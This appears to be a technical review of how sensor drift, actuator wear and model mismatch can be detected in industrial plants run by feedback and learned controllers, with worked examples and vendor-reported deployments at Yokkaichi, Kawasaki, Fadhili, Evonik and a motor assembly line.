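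The ranking may not hold for slow sensor drift. Shuffling removes the daily and seasonal patterns that cause many false alarms in a plant. The "gradual" changes in the benchmark mix old and new conditions, with the new ones becoming more frequent, as when a factory uses up its old granulate alongside a new delivery. A drifting thermocouple changes continuously and does not return to its old state. Cerqueira and colleagues call this incremental drift and exclude it from their framework.

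Lamaakal and colleagues, in their work on image recognition, define three patterns for how the strength of a drift changes over time. Sudden drift jumps from zero to full strength, gradual drift follows an S-shaped curve, and recurring drift rises and falls like a wave. One of their three test streams combined a sudden change in image quality, a gradual change in what the labels meant, and a change that affected only a small group of images. The other two used tissue images from different hospitals and pictures in different styles, such as photographs and sketches.

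A system that only raised alarms took 16 to 28 steps to detect a change, depending on the stream. True labels arrived 50 steps late, so these alarms must have come from signals that need no labels, such as MMD and the model's own uncertainty. The main figures for the combined stream cover all its changes together, so they don't show which pattern was hardest. In the S-shaped formula, the nominal starting time is when the drift has reached half its strength, so a delay counted from there would understate the true delay.

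Fast detection alone didn't solve the problem. The system that only raised alarms took 185 to 260 steps to return to an acceptable error rate. One that also chose a response and checked it against a small random sample of labels took 58 to 88 steps, although it detected the changes at most four steps sooner.

### A detector in simulated metal printing

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (the July 2026 additive-manufacturing study) tested a detector while a model was controlling a process. In the simulation, a laser melts metal to build a steel part in ten layers. A neural network predicts the temperature and depth of the molten pool, and a predictive controller uses these predictions to set the laser power.

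After each measurement, the detector calculates the gradient of the prediction error, or how the error would change if each number in the network's last layer changed slightly. An EWMA smooths these gradients, and a T² statistic measures how far they are from their usual average. The researchers chose gradients because they can reveal a change in the relation between inputs and outcome before the error grows. The method needs a true measurement at every step, and the researchers assume sensors can supply this for the pool's temperature and depth.

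From step 2,000 to step 2,200, the researchers gradually changed the steel's properties by mixing in 7.3% of another steel. The alarm came 239 steps after the change began, or 39 steps after it was complete. At the study's control interval of 35.5 milliseconds, 239 steps take about 8.5 seconds. The alarm came only slightly before the error became pronounced in the temperature curve, at about step 2,250. Retraining after the alarms reduced the average temperature error over the whole print to 35 K, compared with 57 K without retraining.

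A second alarm came at step 4,871, although the researchers hadn't changed anything else. The process itself was changing because the nozzle rises as the part grows, and the network had been retrained on data from only a few layers. The material hadn't changed, but the model did need retraining, which improved its predictions again. With limits on the depth of the molten pool, the detector raised three alarms during one print. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish a change in the material from a move into unfamiliar operating conditions.

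They also tested sudden changes in a simpler simulated system. The detector found the first change after seven steps in all 30 runs. Its later performance depended on how they retrained the network between changes. When they trained only a small correction to each layer, the detector found the second change in every run and then gave false alarms in three. When they retrained only the last layer, false alarms followed in 23 runs. When they retrained the whole network, the detector missed the second change in nine runs. The researchers explain these differences only tentatively, but a plant should evidently retest its detector after every update.

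Tests like these, with the model in control, appear to be uncommon. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of digital twins, which are computer models that track a real system using its data. Fewer than 10% of the studies in that review demonstrated feedback from the model to the physical system.

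### Why slow drift is the hard case

Suppose one of the two thermometers drifts by 0.01 °C a day, and the difference between them still has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C. If a program compares the last 24 hourly readings with the 24 before them, the average change is 0.1 standard deviations. The standard error of that comparison is 0.29 standard deviations, so the drift is too small to distinguish from the scatter on any given day. Because the reference data drift along with the recent data, the daily change stays this small even as the total error grows to 0.3 °C, or three standard deviations, in a month.

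A fixed reference solves this problem. If the program compares each day with the day after the last calibration, the change is 3.5 standard errors by the tenth day. A CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and a fixed mean also works. On average, the sum starts to climb on the fifth day, once the drift exceeds half a standard deviation. With hourly readings, it passes the alarm threshold of 5 about two days later, when the thermometer is off by only 0.07 °C. With one reading a day, the alarm comes after about 15 days, when the error is 0.15 °C.

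A fixed reference also becomes outdated when the process itself changes. Feed temperature varies with the seasons, customers order other grades, and technicians replace parts. Each change raises an alarm until an engineer sets a new reference, which also accepts any sensor drift that has built up. Engineers can avoid some of these alarms and resets by charting a residual that shouldn't depend on the season or the product, such as the difference between two sensors at the same point. Checking the sensor against a calibrated instrument before each reset lets them correct any drift before it becomes part of the new reference.

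Averaging more readings also helps less than the formulas predict. The formulas hold only if scatter cancels out over time, but real processes fluctuate slowly too. If the difference between the thermometers naturally varies by 0.1 °C from week to week, a thousand readings from one week aren't enough to detect a drift of 0.05 °C.

### Detected shifts that don't matter for the product

With enough data, a detector will find differences that have no practical importance. A sensor read every second for twelve days produces about a million readings. With a million readings in each set, the limit for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is so low that the test would flag a shift of 0.005 standard deviations, which is 0.0005 °C for the pair of thermometers.

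The importance of a shift depends partly on the network's local gain for the affected signal. With a gain of 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree, the 0.10 °C drift that CUSUM detected above directly moves the valve by half a percentage point. Engineers can therefore rank alarms by multiplying the estimated shift by the local gain, although feedback may later enlarge or reduce the effect.

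The benefit of faster detection also depends on the back-off, the margin a plant keeps between its normal quality and the limit. Suppose a laboratory measures one product from every batch, and the true quality shifts by one standard deviation towards its limit. About 0.02% of batches then fail in a plant that normally keeps a back-off of 4.5 standard deviations, compared with about 9% in the solvent plant, which kept only 2.33. A three-sigma chart takes 44 batches on average to detect the shift, by which time the solvent plant has made about four bad batches. With CUSUM, it has made about one. The more cautious plant will probably have made none with either chart, so it can use a slower detector with fewer false alarms.

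## Detecting drift when the controller hides it

Even with a well-chosen threshold, a drift detector can miss drift if it monitors a reading that the controller keeps on target. If the heated tank's thermometer reads 0.3 °C high, the controller holds the water at 69.7 °C while the display shows 70.0 °C, so a chart of the display looks normal.

A sudden fault at least leaves a brief trace. *Sensor Fault Detection and Diagnosis Method for AHU Using 1-D CNN* follows one through an air-conditioning unit that cools air with chilled water. The supply-air sensor jumps upwards, the controller sends more water through the coil, and the air gets colder until the reading is back at the set point. Slow drift leaves almost no trace in the reading, because the controller keeps correcting it as it grows. If the sensor drifts by s per control step, the reading settles

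s / (g · k_i)

away from the set point, where g is the process gain and k_i the controller's integral gain. For a drift of 0.01 °C a day, one control step a minute and g·k_i = 0.1, that is 0.00007 °C.

*BRICK-Automated Virtual Temperature Sensors for Sensor Fault Detection, Isolation, and Discrimination* (Chahine and Noura, 2026) shows the same masking in simulated data from a building's ventilation system. The supply air sensor was wrong by 2 or 4 °C for a whole year. Even with a 4 °C error, its readings stayed within their usual range, but their correlation with the temperature of the mixed air upstream of the cooling coil changed. The correlation was −0.33 without a fault, −0.74 with an error of +2 °C and +0.96 with an error of −4 °C.

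### Four changes in one control loop

One example is a dryer for nylon granulate. A heater warms the incoming air, and a controller with integral action holds it at 80 °C. Nobody measures the air's humidity, and the granulate's moisture is known only from occasional samples.

| Change | Temperature reading | Heater command | True product | Can loop data alone identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside disturbance: colder intake air | On target | Higher | Unchanged | No, same as sensor drift |
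| Sensor drift: thermometer reads low | On target | Higher | Too hot, may discolour | No, same as colder intake air |
| Actuator wear: less heat per unit of command | On target | Higher | Unchanged until the heater reaches its limit | Only if the set point or the load changes |
| Unmeasured humidity: damper intake air | On target | Almost unchanged | Too moist | No, same as normal operation |

Cold air, a thermometer that has drifted low and a worn heater all produce a normal reading and a higher command, but the operator should ignore the cold air, recalibrate the thermometer and plan a repair of the heater. A thermometer that has drifted high would lower the command, which would rule out a worn heater as the cause. Damp air is harder to detect because neither the reading nor the command indicates a problem.

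A learned policy without integral action hides slightly less of the drift than one with it. With g·k = 4, a sensor error of 0.3 °C leaves the reading 0.06 °C off target, but so would a draught that, without control, would change the temperature by 0.3 °C.

Hidden sensor errors don't always do much harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated a controller that increases ventilation when the carbon dioxide reading reaches 1,000 parts per million. At eight times the normal drift, 7% of its decisions differed from those of a controller given the true values. Yet energy use differed by only about 0.3%, and the share of time above the limit by 0.2 percentage points. Smoothing the readings made decisions worse because it delayed them. But the simulated drift was equally likely to go up or down, so the effects of unnecessary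 and missed interventions largely cancelled out. Saad Saoud did not test a lasting error in one direction, which thermocouples tend to develop, and expects it could be more damaging.

### Watching the controller's actions

The controller's corrections appear in its commands, so engineers can chart those as well as its readings. Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues, in *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control*, suggest that charting the two separately may make it easier to understand how a disturbance and the controller affect the process.

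Detecting micro-variations requires a very precise correction for normal changes in the controller's commands. If water enters the heated tank at 15 °C and leaves at 70 °C, a sensor error of 0.3 °C changes the steam flow by about 0.5%, and so does a 0.3 °C change in the temperature of the feed water. A chart of the steam flow can therefore show the drift only if it is corrected for the feed temperature to within a few tenths of a degree and for the production rate to within a fraction of a per cent.

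Comparing the command with the actuator's actual position can help distinguish sensor faults from some mechanical ones. In Chahine and Noura's data, the valve's average gap was at most 0.2% of its range when the sensor was wrong, and at least 3% when the valve stuck or leaked. Stuck dampers showed gaps of 35% or more. The gap separated sensor faults from mechanical ones perfectly in this data, but most of the mechanical faults were severe. The test would miss a coil covered in scale if its valve still moved exactly as commanded.

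Neural controllers can compensate for wear so well that a machine's performance becomes a poor indicator of its condition. In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) trained a policy to move a simulated floating robot with eight thrusters to a target. During training, a second network that scored the policy's progress received the true state of every thruster, but the policy never did. With one thruster weakened, the robot reached the target in every trial, and its final position error was 0.055 cm with the thruster at full strength and 0.059 cm with it dead. An engineer could not have detected the failed thruster from the final position alone.

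They also built a version that passes the policy a human-readable estimate of each thruster's condition. Its success rate was 11 percentage points lower. The drop must come from trials with several faulty thrusters, since every version trained this way succeeded when only one was faulty. A plant could avoid the drop by running the estimator beside the controller without connecting the two. But an estimate can also help the controller. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) derives tighter limits on the tracking error when a separate module supplies the severity of an actuator fault. In both cases, the estimator's input data must contain information about the fault. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez think that the robot's motion alone may never reveal a thruster that has jammed partly open, because it adds a constant push whatever the command.

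### A second sensor, virtual sensors and balances

A second thermometer in the tank reveals drift that the controller hides, because the controller cannot keep both readings on target when they disagree. The disagreement alone doesn't show which thermometer has drifted. The steam flow could show this, since it changes only if the control thermometer has drifted, but a third thermometer is easier to interpret than a 0.5% change in steam flow. The third thermometer should be of a different type, because identical thermocouples of the same age may drift together.

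When there is no spare sensor to compare against, a model can predict what the reading should be. Chahine and Noura trained a model for each temperature sensor to predict its reading from the other sensors, the valve and damper positions and the time. An unusually large difference between the predicted and actual readings raises an alarm. When the supply-air sensor read 2 °C too high, this method flagged 83% of the faulty days and no normal ones. Principal component analysis did equally well on this system but worse on a second one, a fan coil unit that heats and cools a room.

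Identifying the faulty sensor was harder than detecting a fault. At errors of 4 °C the faulty sensor had the largest residuals, but at 2 °C the mixed-air sensor did, so a technician who checked the sensor with the largest residuals first would have started with one that worked. Chahine and Noura tested only constant errors, and even the smallest was five to ten times the drift that Chen and colleagues measured in thermocouples at 350 °C.

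Once a plant has an estimate of the sensor's error, the controller can subtract it from the reading. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) does this for the current in a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Without the correction, the controller brings the measured current to the set point while the true current stays off it. But if the estimator treats a real disturbance as a sensor error, subtracting it makes a correct reading wrong.

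Mass and energy balances provide another check. Data reconciliation looks for adjusted values x̂_i that satisfy all the balances while staying as close as possible to the readings x_i. It minimises

Σ (x̂_i − x_i)² / σ_i²

where σ_i is the usual random error of each instrument, so that the least precise readings move most.

Suppose a controller holds a feed at 100 tonnes per hour, and the feed then splits into two metered branches. If the feed meter starts to read 1.5 tonnes per hour too high, the controller keeps the reading at 100.0 by reducing the true flow to 98.5. The branch meters then read 59.1 and 39.4, which add up to 1.5 less than the feed reading. If each meter's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5, the imbalance has a standard deviation of 0.87, so a gap of 1.5 in a single set of readings could be chance. Averaged over nine independent sets, the same gap is more than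 five standard errors from zero.

Reconciliation alone would now adjust the values to 99.5, 59.6 and 39.9, spreading the error over two meters that were right. Locating the fault requires overlapping balances. If another meter further down the first branch also reads 59.1, both readings are probably correct, and the fault is probably in the feed meter or the meter on the other branch.

An energy balance can't detect a fault in a sensor whose readings it doesn't use. Chahine and Noura also tried a balance for the box where outdoor and returning air mix, upstream of the faulty sensor. They scored it by the chance that it rates a faulty day as more abnormal than a normal one. It scored between 0.33 and 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. *Model-Based Fault Diagnosis and Fault Tolerant Control for Safety-Critical Chemical Reactors* reports better results for a simulated reactor under PI control,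 using calculations that include the energy balance of its cooling jacket. With a sensor fault and a coolant-flow fault, the residuals gradually approached the true sizes of the faults.

### How often to sample the product

Of these checks, only laboratory samples can also detect the damp air in the dryer, because they measure the product itself. The number of samples a plant needs depends on the size of the error and the scatter of the results.

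Suppose an online analyser starts to read a product's purity 0.2 percentage points too high on Monday morning. The controller then holds the true purity 0.2 points too low. Laboratory results scatter with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 points. The plant averages its results over the week, accepts a false alarm in 1% of weeks and wants a 90% chance of finding an error of size D. It needs

n ≥ ((2.58 + 1.28) · σ / D)²

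independent samples, where 2.58 comes from the false-alarm rate and 1.28 from the chance of detection.

| Analyser error | Samples in the week | One sample every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 4 | 42 hours |
| 0.2 points | 15 | 11 hours |
| 0.1 points | 60 | 2.8 hours |

With one sample a day, the smallest error the plant can find this reliably is 0.29 points.

Technicians can find the error with fewer laboratory samples if they note the analyser's reading when they take each sample, then average the differences between the laboratory results and those readings. Much of the scatter is often real variation in the product, which the analyser also measures, so this variation cancels. If that halves the scatter to 0.1 points, 4 samples rather than 15 are enough to find an error of 0.2 points.

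Gradual drift takes more samples to detect. If the error grows steadily from zero to 0.2 points over the week, it averages only 0.1 points, and the original method needs about 60 samples. Taking them all on the last day reduces this to about 18, provided their errors are still independent. A plant that recalibrates weekly would therefore do better to concentrate its samples just before each calibration than to spread them evenly.

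Recalibrating a sensor can look like a fault. *A Holistic Evaluation of Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* describes how the recorded value jumps when technicians recalibrate a sensor in a wastewater plant, even though the water hasn't changed. If the sensor is part of a control loop, the process may then change too. In the tank, the corrected reading drops to 69.7 °C and the controller adds steam. A detector on the steam flow needs a record of the calibration, or it may report the correction as new drift.

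### Test signals and tests for model mismatch

A small, deliberate change in set point can distinguish a worn actuator from a constant sensor error. An engineer raises the tank's set point by 0.4 °C, waits for the loop to settle and compares the steam command before and after. A constant sensor error or a steady draught affects both commands equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A heating system that delivers 10% less heat per unit of command needs an 11% larger change in command. A sensor error that grows with temperature doesn't cancel and could be mistaken for wear. The method also assumes that the reading settles at the new set point, which may not happen under a learned policy without integral action.

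A smaller test signal requires a longer test. Suppose ordinary disturbances make the steam command scatter by as much as a 0.1 °C change in set point would move it. If the set point alternates between two values 0.4 °C apart, detecting the 10% loss at three standard errors takes about 180 independent readings. If the values are 0.2 °C apart, it takes about 730.

*Model life extension for continuous process* (2023) notes that such tests disturb production and require operators to watch the process while they run, so they should be as small or as short as accuracy permits. It proposes using routine operating data instead, since plants change their set points every few months anyway and the process ages much more slowly than that. This method does not disturb production, but a plant may have to wait months for the next informative set-point change.

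Changing the set point cannot reveal a constant sensor error, because the error is the same before and after the change and cancels out. To detect it, technicians need a known reference, such as a sample of certified composition for an analyser.

Tests for model mismatch use similar evidence from the residuals of a process model. If the heater has lost 10% of its strength, the model overestimates the temperature most when the command is high, so the residual varies with the command. A constant sensor error shifts the residual by the same amount at every command. Feedback can correlate the residual with the command even when the model is right, because a cold draught lowers the reading and the controller then raises the command. Schulte and colleagues cite earlier work that uses partial correlations, which are the correlations left after removing what other signals explain. They also cite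 a method for distinguishing errors in the process model from errors in the disturbance model, but add that these tests don't measure how much a mismatch matters for control.

### The pressure sensor that needed cleaning

In injection moulding, a sensor in the mould records how the pressure rises and falls while each part forms. The height and shape of this curve depend partly on the holding pressure, which the machine maintains after filling the mould. *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control* (Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the curve's peak rises and the right response is to clean the sensor. A controller that accounts only for the machine settings would instead lower the holding pressure, as if it were too high. This would bring the recorded curve back to normal but leave the plastic under too little pressure. For this reason, the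 paper rules out fully automatic control in this setting.

The model compares a reference curve with a new one and estimates which changes in holding pressure, injection speed and mould temperature would explain the difference. A neural network reduces each curve to ten numbers, and one more layer converts the difference between the two sets into changes in the three settings. Another part of the model predicts the new curve's ten numbers from the old ones and the change in settings. The aim is for each setting to change the ten numbers in its own recognisable way, so that a technician can tell which setting to suspect.

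For each of two products, Yan and colleagues recorded ten mouldings at each of 27 combinations of settings. They trained the model on 80 curves from the eight most extreme combinations and tested it on the other 19 combinations. They treated the changes in the three settings as a single direction and measured the angle between the true and predicted directions. The best average errors were 10.6° for one product and 12.1° for the other. If only the holding pressure had changed, a model with an error of that size would also predict a change in the other settings, about a fifth as large.

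The model separated holding pressure and mould temperature well, but not injection speed, which is closely linked to pressure in practice. Training it first on a third product reduced the error for one product from 18.2° to 10.6° but raised it for the other from 12.1° to 23.9°. A factory therefore can't assume that training on one mould will help with another.

Real causes, such as a dirty sensor, are hard to reproduce, so Yan and colleagues imitated their effects by changing the machine settings. The model can therefore identify a curve as similar to one from a higher holding pressure, but it cannot distinguish a change in pressure from a change in the sensor. Weighing a few parts would help separate the two. The parts should be heavier if the plastic really is under more pressure, and should weigh the same as before if only the sensor has changed.

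Even a correct diagnosis may not settle which action to take. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated 20 fault scenarios in a chemical plant supervised by language models. In four of them, all involving lost condenser cooling, they found no single supervisory action that would have let the plant recover.

### Locating drift in a layered system

In a plant with operators, a neural network and ordinary controllers, drift can also start in the software or in the rules it follows. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for finding where drift starts. The benchmark uses 1,918 step-by-step records of simulated household tasks, each with one deviation inserted in one of five layers.

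| Layer | Deviation in the household task | Possible equivalent in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| State | Someone has moved an object | Damp granulate |
| Observation | The agent misidentifies an object | Drifting sensor |
| Decision | The agent repeats an action | Faulty update of a network |
| Rules | A new rule forbids an action | Changed operating limit |
| Control | A person takes over | Operator switches to manual |

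The benchmark's first results were inflated because one data field, which the program filled in when it inserted the deviation, revealed the starting time. A Transformer network found the exact starting step in 98% of cases with this field and in 22% without it. Removing the field also lowered the network's score for naming the layer from 0.82 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.2. Its score for naming the specific mechanism, such as an object hidden from view, fell from 0.65 to 0.41. Other tests of drift detectors on artificially inserted faults could have the same problem.

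With the field removed, the best model, a recurrent network, scored 0.76 for identifying the layer, and simple logistic regression scored 0.70. Another recurrent network located the start of the deviation to within three steps in 67% of cases. The models recognised changed rules and human takeovers almost perfectly. Their errors in identifying the layer came mostly from confusing state with observation, which is like failing to tell whether the tank has cooled or its thermometer has drifted.

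The scores don't transfer to factories. The inserted deviations were cleaner than the gradual, mixed ones that occur in practice, and Zuniga and colleagues did not test industrial control. The record format is more immediately useful because it puts observations, actions, active rules and human interventions on a common timeline. Many systems log these separately, but an engineer who wants to know whether a valve moved before or after a sensor reading changed needs them on the same clock.

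## Reports from plants and lines run by learned controllers

Learned controllers have run real production equipment for periods ranging from a few hours to more than a year. The results for all five cases in the table come from companies that supplied or own the system, so they are weaker evidence than an outside evaluation. They still include useful details about designs, fallbacks and how operators reacted.

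| Site | What the learned system does | Reported operation | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, Japan: butadiene column | Sets two valves | 35 days in early 2022, then routine use | Supplier and owner |
| Kawasaki, Japan: butadiene extraction | Sets nine valves | Continuous from January 2023 | Owner and developer |
| Fadhili, Saudi Arabia: gas treatment | Several agents control the removal of acid gases | In operation by October 2025 | Supplier |
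| Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium: chemical plants | Recommends settings to operators | In use in November 2026 | Owner |
| Pohang, South Korea: motor line | Guides a robot that inserts and solders cables | 5 hours 10 minutes | Supplier, in its own factory |

### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column at Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Its owner, now called ENEOS Materials, was part of the chemical company JSR until 2022. The column is heated by boiler steam and by waste heat from other processes. Changes in the supply of waste heat, rain and sudden changes in air temperature all disturb the liquid level, which can harm the product. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story with staff interviews, explains that conventional automation had failed to cope with these disturbances,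 so operators set the two key valves by hand.

Yokogawa trained the new controller with FKDPP, a reinforcement learning method it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. FKDPP builds its policy from kernels, the similarity functions also used in the MMD drift test, so the results are evidence about learned controllers in general more than about neural networks.

The controller learned on a simulator. This learning takes about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers then tested the controller on past operating data, including periods with problems, and afterward on live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Operators typed its valve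 settings into the control system themselves before the controller began to act directly.

It then ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The plant had required at least 30 days, and the run ended with a planned maintenance shutdown. All the product met its specifications. The column had already made on-spec product most of the time, with occasional short upsets, so there was limited room for improvement.

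The test resumed after the shutdown and lasted almost a year in all, so the evidence on how the controller copes with the seasons isn't limited to five weeks in winter. Yokogawa (2023) reports stable control while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the owner formally adopted the system in March 2023. This is good evidence that the controller can handle weather, at least at this column. Weather disturbs the liquid level, which the controller can measure and correct.

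The evidence about drift in the level gauge is much weaker, because the controller would mask such drift. The staff use a version of the controller that keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they would like to reach 2%, but both figures refer to the level the gauge records. Shipment tests would reveal a gauge error only if it affected the product enough.

The largest reported benefit is a 40% cut in the steam used to maintain the liquid level, compared with what operators had used before. The column's total heat use may have fallen by less, or not at all, because waste heat can replace steam. For example, if the column takes 50 units of heat from steam and 50 from waste heat, and the controller raises the waste heat to 70, steam falls to 30, a 40% cut, while the total stays at 100. The column then depends more on waste heat, which varies, so the controller has more variation to correct.

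The saving was also measured against manual control, whose results depended on the operator's skill, so it doesn't show how much a learned controller would gain over a working conventional one.

### Conflicting accounts of the restart

A maintenance shutdown is a useful natural test of a frozen model, because the plant restarts with cleaned equipment and replaced parts. Accounts of the restart at Yokkaichi conflict. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same control model could remain in use even after modifications to the plant. Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, also write in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) that the model resumed without retraining. But according to the customer story, a new version with even higher stability began operation in April 2022, after Yokogawa had studied the controller's behaviour and data analyses from the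 plant.

Both accounts could be true if the old model restarted the column and the new one soon replaced it, or if engineers revised the model without retraining it. If the old model stayed in service, the year-long test is evidence that a frozen controller tolerated both the maintenance and the seasons. If engineers replaced it in April, most of the year's results come from a controller they had improved using experience from the real column.

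Other developers plan regular updates. appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes a controller that relies on a neural network model of the plant, updated at regular intervals. It reports a 60% lower control error and a drop in manual control from 20 days to less than one. But it doesn't name the plant or give the period over which the 20 days were counted. It also gives no results from just before and just after an update, which would show how much the model had deteriorated since the previous update.

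### Operators who wanted to stop the AI

During the 35-day run, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the AI. It was using the valves in ways they had not thought of, which made them a little nervous. The staff say the operators now feel comfortable with it, and that people can learn from watching it.

The calls don't contradict Yokogawa's statement that the run required "basically, no human intervention", since asking to stop a controller is not the same as stopping it. Still, it would be useful to know what the operators saw, because an unusual valve movement could be a good response to a change in the weather or a mistaken response to a faulty reading. Operators who can't predict a controller's normal actions will find it hard to recognise abnormal ones, and they may become less likely to question surprising actions as they get used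 to them.

The plant's fallback is to stop the AI and return to normal operation through the control system. The existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment remain in place, but they protect against dangerous conditions, not small, lasting errors.

At this column, normal operation also means people set the two valves by hand. They did this routinely until 2022, but the skill is likely to fade if they rarely use it. Masataka Masutani, who heads production technology at ENEOS Materials, mentions the retirement of experienced staff as one of the industry's challenges. Over time, the plant may therefore have fewer people who can take over from the controller, unless it lets operators practise.

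The team has a second fallback for updates. At the time of the interviews, they were working on a new model and planned to return to the current one if it failed. This fallback works less well if the column has changed since the older model last ran.

### Continuous operation at Kawasaki

At its Kawasaki refinery, the oil company ENEOS uses a different system, which it developed with the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks. *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (Preferred Networks, 2021) describes an initial two-day trial on a butadiene extraction unit. When ENEOS (2023) was published, the system had been running continuously since January 2023. It uses 363 sensors, monitors 13 key quantities such as temperatures and pressures, and adjusts nine valves at once. ENEOS reports that it is more economical and efficient than manual operation, but gives no percentages.

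A system with 363 sensors will encounter sensor drift sooner or later. If only one sensor in a hundred drifted appreciably each month, there would be about 44 cases a year. The system ran continuously for months, which suggests that it tolerated any drift or that technicians corrected it in time. The announcement includes no calibration records that would help decide which.

ENEOS has also put the system into regular use on its crude oil distillation unit. That unit has 24 key quantities and 930 sensors, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A chart in ENEOS (2024) illustrates how the AI keeps a product property stable under outside disturbances. According to a note beside it, the chart had already appeared in the announcement about the butadiene unit, so it adds no new evidence about crude oil. The chart also could not reveal drift in the sensor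 or estimate that produced the plotted value.

### Several agents at the Fadhili gas plant

At the Fadhili plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco, several FKDPP agents together control the removal of hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, known as acid gases, from natural gas. An amine solution absorbs the acid gases, and steam then heats the solution to drive them out.

Yokogawa (2025) describes introducing control agents in three phases, each adding sections of the process, until the agents controlled its core. Yokogawa first trained them on a simulator and evaluated their reliability, then connected them to the CENTUM control system so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. Adding agents in stages is sensible because engineers can check how they interact before adding the next section. Each agent's actions can disturb the part of the process that another controls, and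 two feedback loops that are stable separately can make each other oscillate.

Yokogawa reported initial results of 10 to 15% less amine and steam use, around 5% less electricity use, a more stable process and far fewer manual interventions, "despite ambient condition changes". A detailed evaluation was still under way, but Yokogawa's chief executive said the results had already exceeded expectations. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* repeats Yokogawa's figures, so it is not a second source.

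The claim about ambient conditions is hard to assess because the announcement does not give the temperature range or the length of the comparison. Weather could also have contributed to the savings, since amine absorbs acid gases less well when it is warm and a plant may need to circulate more of it in summer. If the baseline came from hot months and the trial from cooler ones, amine and steam use could have fallen without any improvement in control. Comparing days with similar weather, gas flow and gas composition would remove most of this uncertainty.

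It would also help to know how much hydrogen sulphide remained in the treated gas. If the agents used less amine by letting the hydrogen sulphide level rise towards its limit, part of the saving came from keeping a smaller margin below that limit.

### Recommendations at Evonik Oxeno

The COMPAS system at Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals from hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms, gives recommendations to operators, who make the final decision. It uses what Evonik calls grey-box models, which combine physical simulation with machine learning. Engineers build the simulation from physical laws and measured material properties, and check it against operating data. A full simulation can take hours, but the models trained on it produce a recommendation within seconds.

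The simulation can cover conditions that are rare or absent in the plant's records, such as an unusual feed composition. But a trained model can only reproduce the simulation it learned from. If a column's trays foul after engineers validate the simulation, and no simulated scenario included fouling, the model will recommend settings for a cleaner column than the plant now has.

One application is separating 1-butene from similar molecules, which takes a lot of energy. In the first applications, steam consumption per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8%. The team forecasts long-term savings of 9 to 18%.

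Some of the saving probably comes from running closer to the limits, since the models help to reduce the traditional safety margins. The rest may come from better combinations of settings at the same purity, which would leave the protection against drift intact. Steam figures don't show how much comes from each source. Comparing laboratory purity results from before and after the change could help separate them, because a smaller margin would move the average closer to the limit.

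Falling back is easier here than at Yokkaichi, because operators who distrust a recommendation can ignore it and run the plant as they did before. They also stay in practice, because they still make every change themselves.

### Five hours on a motor line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes the results and failures of a system that Neuromeka, a South Korean robot manufacturer, tested on an electric motor line in its own factory. Kim, Nguyen and their colleagues all work for the company.

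The robot picks up a motor, inserts three cables into holes in its circuit board and solders them. The motors lie in random positions, the holes vary in position, and the cables bend. The clearance between cable and hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. Workers had therefore done this step by hand, although machines already did most of the rest.

Kim and colleagues used learning only where the parts vary. An ordinary program determines the order of the steps, and the robot replays taught motions for everything that is the same each time. Neural networks guide the robot when it grasps the motor, inserts the cables and approaches with the soldering iron. This division lets engineers test and debug each step separately. It also reduces the data needed, and less than 20 minutes of recordings per task was enough. In 150 trials of each task, the networks succeeded more than 99% of the time and outperformed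 both the conventional camera-based controllers and the networks without this specialised design.

The division also affects how the system would respond to wear. The networks use camera images to correct the robot's position relative to the motor or hole, so a slightly worn robot joint should do little harm in those steps, but the taught motions have no such correction. Kim and colleagues also kept some variation from reaching the networks. A lamp provides steady light, and the software crops the images around the target hole, which keeps scorch marks and finished joints elsewhere on the board mostly out of view.

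In the factory test, the robot completed 108 motors in 5 hours 10 minutes, excluding three stoppages, one for a jammed solder feeder and two because the operator had forgotten to load cables. Of the 324 cable operations, 322 (99.4%) succeeded. The two failures affected different motors, so 98.1% of motors were right the first time. With so few failures, the true failure rate per cable could plausibly be from about 0.1% to 2.2%.

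Both failures had the same cause. The cable tip caught on the edge of the hole, bent as the robot pushed, then snapped in and vibrated. The cable was fully inserted for a moment, and the network that estimates success classified the task as complete. That estimate was apparently right at the time, but the program stopped the insertion immediately, before the cable had settled. The cable ended up only partly in the hole and later came loose. An operator found both faults during routine quality checks and repaired each in about 47 seconds.

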